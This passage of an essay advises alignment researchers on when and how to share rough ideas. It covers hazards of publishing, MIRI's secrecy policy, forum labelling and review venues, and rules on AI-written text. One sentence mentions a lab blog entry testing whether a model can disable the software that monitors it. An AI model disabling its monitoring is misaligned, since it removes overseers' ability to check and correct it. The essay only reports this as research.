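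The sum counts everyone's time equally, although a senior researcher's hour may be worth more to the field than a beginner's. It also counts every reader as finishing the post, when many will give up on a confusing one after a paragraph. And it leaves out the benefit to readers of getting a good idea months earlier, which could easily be worth ten minutes to somebody working on the same problem.

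The most serious omission is the harm done by false ideas that spread. The sum assumes that the damage ends once somebody spots a fatal flaw, but some people will read the post and never see the correction, and a few may build their own work on the false idea. An epistemic status helps, but readers who repeat a striking claim may drop the caveat. The case for a small audience is therefore stronger when an idea is persuasive and hard to test. A dull technical conjecture with the same chance of being wrong would do much less damage.

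### Could the idea speed up dangerous capabilities?

Some alignment research could also help people build more powerful AI. For example, a better understanding of how a system learns might show developers how to make it safer and how to make it learn faster. Publishing such a result could do more harm than good if more capable systems arrive before anyone can control them.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment organisations, made the best-known attempt to deal with this by secrecy. In November 2018 its executive director, Nate Soares, announced in *2018 update* that MIRI had begun new research and would not release the technical details any time soon. Under its new "nondisclosed-by-default" policy, MIRI would keep most results internal unless it decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit for safety. MIRI's *2018 in review*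 (2019) confirmed that the policy applied to its research overall.

Part of MIRI's new work was a search for an alternative to gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments that developers use to train most modern AI systems. MIRI wanted something as widely useful but easier to understand and control. An organisation might understandably hesitate to publish such a method. MIRI had been cautious even about abstract results. Anna Salamon, one of its board members, recalled that it had checked "paranoidly" whether its work on logical induction was dangerous before releasing it. Logical induction is a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved, and it involved no practical engineering.

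The policy fit poorly with MIRI's stated purpose. Soares described the goal as "deconfusion", or learning to think about a subject without talking nonsense, and argued that it was valuable because one person could pass it on to others. His examples included Michael Faraday's intuitions about electricity and magnetism, which helped the field grow quickly once James Clerk Maxwell put them into equations that others could use. MIRI intended to pass on its understanding before anyone built smarter-than-human AI, but until it did, outsiders could neither use the work nor check it for mistakes.

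In *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (Axios, 2018), Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, said that the policy would at least give the community data about the consequences of such a step. The policy produced very little data. Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, reports that MIRI later acknowledged that its main research initiative had "largely failed". MIRI changed its strategy in 2023. In its account of the change, MIRI (2024) wrote that it expected to put policy and public communication ahead of research, and that it thought the alignment field was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction.

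The failure does not show that secrecy was a mistake. The research may have been too hard to succeed under any policy, and if the ideas had been dangerous, keeping them private would have been right even if they led nowhere. But secrecy kept other researchers from learning much from the failed approaches, and some may have repeated them. Hill and Stein mention the same problem in science generally, where unreported dead ends lead people to duplicate each other's work.

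The companies that build the most capable AI systems now face a similar conflict. In a quick take of May 2026, the alignment researcher Daniel Tan, who collects such posts in *Notes* (2026), guessed that AI labs probably have an "internal warehouse" of alignment findings that they can never publish. Tan thinks the findings are too close to secrets about making models more capable, such as the details of post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from large amounts of text. Tan suggests that this might explain why a recent Anthropic post about shaping its model Claude's motivations gave so little detail.

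If Tan is right, the public loses safety research. When a lab withholds a training method, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is trying to prevent the spread of a dangerous capability or protect its lead over competitors. Independent researchers usually have less to gain commercially from withholding an idea, so they can better judge it by the harm it could do.

Authors should judge whether an idea is dangerous before they weigh feedback, credit or readers' time, because publishing, unlike waiting, cannot be undone. A useful test is to ask what a competent engineer could build with the idea that they could not build already. For a criticism of someone's argument, or a new way to describe a known risk, the answer will usually be nothing. A method that makes training much more efficient would let engineers build more, even if its author found it while working on safety, so it should go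 first to one or two people who understand the danger and can keep it private.

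## How to share a rough idea and finish it later

An author who has decided that an idea is safe to share still has to pick readers, tell them what state the idea is in, and later decide whether it deserves more work. AI has complicated all of this, because anyone can now produce a fluent article with it about an idea they have barely considered.

### Choosing the audience

A private draft, usually a shared document that a few people can comment on, suits an idea the author can't yet defend. At least one reader should come from outside the project, because close collaborators share the author's assumptions and may fill in a missing step without noticing. In 2023, authors without such contacts could ask LessWrong's team for comments on a draft if they had at least 100 karma (points from other users' votes). One user reported getting comments within a day or two.

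A quick take suits a single claim or question that fits into a few paragraphs, but an idea left there is hard to find or cite a year later. An argument whose steps depend on each other needs a full post, because readers must see the steps to find a broken one. But a long post with headings can look more finished than it is.

Researchers at a company or institute can also publish research notes. The AI company Anthropic posts informal updates from its interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models. The team asks readers to treat these results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, not like a mature paper. Anthropic's alignment researchers adopted the idea for their *Alignment Science Blog*, where they release early findings that don't justify a full publication but might help people working on similar problems. One entry from 2024 tests in a toy setting whether a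 model can disable the software that monitors it. But the blog also lists some of the company's major papers, so readers can't tell from the venue alone how finished a piece is. They may also mistake a tentative note for the company's settled view.

### Labelling the text

Besides the author's confidence and effort, a good epistemic status names what nobody has checked and asks for a particular kind of comment.

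The Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as they can, has a template for this. It holds an event called Draft Amnesty, most recently in the week of 23 February 2026, when users may post scrappy or incomplete work "with impunity". EA Forum's *Draft Amnesty (2026)* supplies a notice for the top of the post, warning that the draft may lack polish, careful thought or fact-checking. Below the warning, the author keeps one of three requests, which in substance are:

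1. I just want to get this out. Please help me develop the idea, because criticism of the argument is less useful for now.
2. The content is nearly there and only the polish is missing. Please comment as you would on any post.
3. I would not have posted this without the event. Criticise whatever you like, but be nice.

The first request is a poor choice for most alignment ideas because discouraging criticism gives up the best reason for posting early. The general warning also doesn't identify which part readers should check. A more useful label might read: "I am about 70 percent sure of the main claim. I tested it on one small model and have not checked whether step three holds for larger ones. Please attack step three." Jaffe and Quinn wanted such warnings in a paper's title, which also makes sense on a forum, where many people will see only the title.

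### How clear an unfinished text must be

A label doesn't help readers who can't follow the text. In 2023 one writer told alignment researchers to write far more clearly, because their field has no agreed basics. Biologists share genetics and evolution, and can refer anyone who rejects them to a textbook, but alignment researchers start from different assumptions and have read different things. A step that seems too obvious to write down will therefore confuse somebody, possibly the person who most needed the idea. The writer advised them to spell out every step, explain each concept in several ways, link to their assumptions and draw diagrams, "to the point of self-parody". Small groups that already share their assumptions could be a little less thorough.

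One reader agreed, at least for professionals, reasoning that researchers are in effect professional writers. Another was torn, because they often had ideas but little energy to write them up. People in that position will post nothing if every post has to be fully clear. The second reader suggested labelling posts as either "trying to clarify" or "just getting an idea out there".

The original writer later admitted to ignoring half-formed ideas that are hard to describe, and recommended quick takes, private drafts and titles that include "Half-Baked Idea". The writer also admitted that the article had several clarity problems, which somewhat supports the objection.

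Much of the disagreement disappears once we sort the advice by how long it takes to follow. Diagrams and repeated explanations take hours. Stating the claim in one sentence, listing the steps and marking the doubtful one might take twenty minutes, and readers need all three. An author with only an hour should do these and leave out whatever remains unclear. Thurston's hints about foliations were also brief, but he didn't explain them, and few of his readers could use them.

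### Deciding what to finish, and in what form

Most rough ideas don't need a second version. An idea is worth finishing if critics have tried and failed to find a serious flaw in it and somebody wants to build on it. The author then has to choose between writing a better post and writing an academic paper, and alignment researchers disagree about which is the better use of time.

One argument for writing papers is that the author does the work but most of the benefit goes to other people, so researchers who consider only their own interests will write too few. One advocate of papers added that researchers can easily believe they are making progress when reviewers would quickly show that they had unknowingly repeated existing work. Newcomers who write only posts may also never learn to write papers, and have little to show anyone outside the community. An outside reader gave an example of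 the resulting isolation, in which contributors discussed applying the mathematics of complex systems to language models as though nobody had thought of it before.

A researcher who worked on alignment and neuroscience replied that posts take "absurdly less time" than papers. For some projects, getting papers into machine-learning conferences would cut the amount of research done by half or more, and might push people towards topics that conferences like. A paper doesn't guarantee readers either. When this researcher wrote posts for neuroscientists and emailed the ones whose work the posts discussed, some answered that nobody but their collaborators and referees had ever read the paper so closely.

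The advocate accepted that this worked but thought it unusual, because few people contact strangers so persistently and this researcher's doctorate made it easier to get a hearing. That seems right, so the choice between a post and a paper depends on the author. A paper helps an unknown researcher more than an established one who knows the relevant academics and can often reach them with a post.

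Both of them saw merit in a preprint, which is a paper that its author posts on a public server without waiting for peer review. Academics can read and cite it, but nobody has a duty to examine it. It takes much less time than a conference paper, and the author can still submit it to a journal, read the reviews and then decide whether to go on.

Whatever form the finished version takes, the author should add a link to it in the rough post and say what changed. Otherwise people will keep finding the old argument, including any part the author has since abandoned.

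### Getting it reviewed

In 2021 one researcher proposed a journal for alignment, arguing that work confined to preprint servers or the Alignment Forum rarely gets deep feedback. A commenter with several physics publications doubted that a journal would help. The commenter said that reviewers had made only one useful remark, about a typo in an equation, and that the rest had been gatekeeping. After hearing that review sometimes works well, the commenter softened this view and thought that reviewers might take more care when asked personally than when responding to a public post.

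LessWrong users hold a less formal yearly review of older posts. *Review AI Alignment posts* asked alignment researchers to join the review of posts from 2021, for which users had nominated 88 alignment posts. One researcher predicted that reviewers would repeat old disagreements about which work was worth doing, and that they would need better judgement than the authors to catch real errors. Another replied that reviewers only need to make different mistakes from the authors. The first researcher accepted this but still expected reviewers to miss the problems.

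The sceptical researcher did review other people's papers, but privately. Making those comments public would take perhaps ten times as much work, because they would have to make sense to readers with very different backgrounds. An author who wants detailed criticism should therefore ask a specific person for it and let them give it privately.

The Alignment Journal, announced in 2026, tries to motivate reviewers by paying them and by publishing their summary alongside each accepted paper. The summary covers who should read the paper, what it contributes and what its caveats are. These summaries partly address the complaint about gatekeeping, since readers learn more than just that a paper was accepted. The journal is meant for work that needs stricter assessment than a blog post gets but doesn't suit a machine-learning conference, for instance because it doesn't improve any standard test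 score. The founders admit that they could create a "status-chasing bottleneck".

Few rough ideas would meet the Alignment Journal's criteria. A paper must be correct, offer insight and be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. Its main claim should still matter if the reader forgets the particular model or dataset behind it. The editors will consider "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong", but they reject most position essays without review. They also want negative results, including failed attempts to make an idea mathematical, provided the author can explain the failure. Such work usually goes unpublished, as MIRI's did.

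Every submission to the journal must already be a public preprint, unless preprint servers don't accept that type of paper. Authors can therefore share an idea early, turn it into a preprint and then submit it.

In *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) invited everyone to submit. The journal's home page lists four papers under review, two of which have no reviewers yet, so it is too early to tell whether its reviewers will catch errors that forum readers miss.

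### When a chatbot can write the text

Clear prose is no longer evidence that its author has thought about the subject, and authors can fool themselves with it as well as their readers. One LessWrong user wrote a comment by hand, then had Claude produce a shorter version and posted both, thinking Claude's was better. A moderator found Claude's version almost empty. In it, Claude called for a signal of quality without suggesting how to get one, which was the whole difficulty. The user reread it and agreed. It had looked good enough at first glance that the user forgot to criticise it as they would their own writing.

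If a chatbot cuts polishing from 40 hours to 4, the break-even point in the earlier calculation of readers' time falls from 144 readers to about 14, and polishing first almost always looks like the better choice. But authors find many of their mistakes during those 40 hours, so readers may get a tidy text that still contains all of those mistakes.

In 2025 a LessWrong moderator reported that 10 to 20 new users a day were submitting posts, mostly AI-written, about an emerging mind they believed they had found in a chatbot. A colleague's figures suggested about eight a day, up from less than one. A reader who suspected that chatbots were sending these people to the site spent twenty minutes informally asking several of them, including ChatGPT, where to post such material. All of them suggested LessWrong, and some also suggested the Alignment Forum.

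Months later the moderator was seeing fewer of these posts and more reports of plausible machine-learning experiments, which usually didn't explain why the result mattered. The team disagreed about whether a couple of them were legitimate. A newcomer with a real idea now has to stand out from this material, probably best by explaining early on, in their own words, why the result matters and what would prove it wrong.

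LessWrong now requires authors to put AI-written text in marked blocks that name the model. The rule also covers human text that an AI has substantially rewritten, and AI text that a human has edited. It exempts code, light editing by AI and AI help with research. Software scores the rest of each post for AI writing and rejects the post if the score is too high, even when the author is an established user. The previous rule asked authors who used AI to spend at least a minute on every 50 words.

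The site's staff argue that readers want to know what the author believes. If someone asks why the author is so confident of a claim, "a chatbot wrote that sentence" is a bad answer. This matters especially for rough ideas, because they need qualifiers to show how confident the author is, and AI editing often adds or changes them.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, objected that the rule treats careful use of AI the same as careless use. Nanda dictates drafts, has an AI tidy them and then edits the result, and feared that several popular posts would need a label that readers would take as a sign of poor quality. The staff replied that light tidying of dictated text was fine and that their detector had not flagged the posts. Dictation may therefore suit authors who have ideas but little energy for writing.

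The EA Forum relied on authors to disclose their use of AI until July 2026. According to its moderators, some people disclosed uses that didn't matter, while others posted low-effort AI text under a note claiming that they had substantially edited it and stood by it. The site now labels posts automatically, using an AI detector's score. An epistemic status has the same weakness as those disclosures, since anybody can claim to have spent a week on an idea.

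AI can now produce mathematics that is correct and complete but that hardly anyone can read. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. A computer had checked that proof, but Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote that people had understood almost none of the proofs in the release. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, mentions that a colleague asked Claude for a better-written version and got one. The explanation of a computer-checked proof can come later, but no program can check an informal alignment argument in that way, so its author still has to understand it.

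STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has begun to test directly whether authors understand their work. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* warns that AI now lets people produce papers on important problems without understanding the problem or the field. For the 2027 conference, all submissions must be public and under the authors' real names, and each author may appear on at most five. For each submission, an author must also record a 20- to 30-minute video explaining the work. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, AI may help with the slides, but an author must appear on screen and give the talk, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

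The previous two conferences drew about 800 submissions each, and the organisers expected between 1,200 and 1,600 for 2027. STOC's public list shows 1,665. Submissions roughly doubled despite the limits, though nobody knows how many there would have been without them.

The rules may also discourage early sharing. Authors used to be able to submit preliminary results and extend them before publication, because reviewers were not supposed to build on unpublished work. In *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow expects some authors to hold such results back now that every submission is public from the start. Fortnow also worries that the videos will count against non-native English speakers. The organisers say they want complete papers, not drafts rushed to meet a deadline.

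Hiring may change in the same way. In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) reports a proposal from a group of theory faculty that departments consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards and test how well the candidate understands them. Under such a rule, a long list of quick papers would count for little.

An alignment researcher can adapt the video test by explaining the idea to a colleague for twenty minutes before posting, without reading from the text. If the author can't answer a question, it may only need to be listed in the label as unchecked. But an author who can't say what the claim is, or why anyone should believe it, doesn't yet have an idea to share, however well the draft reads.
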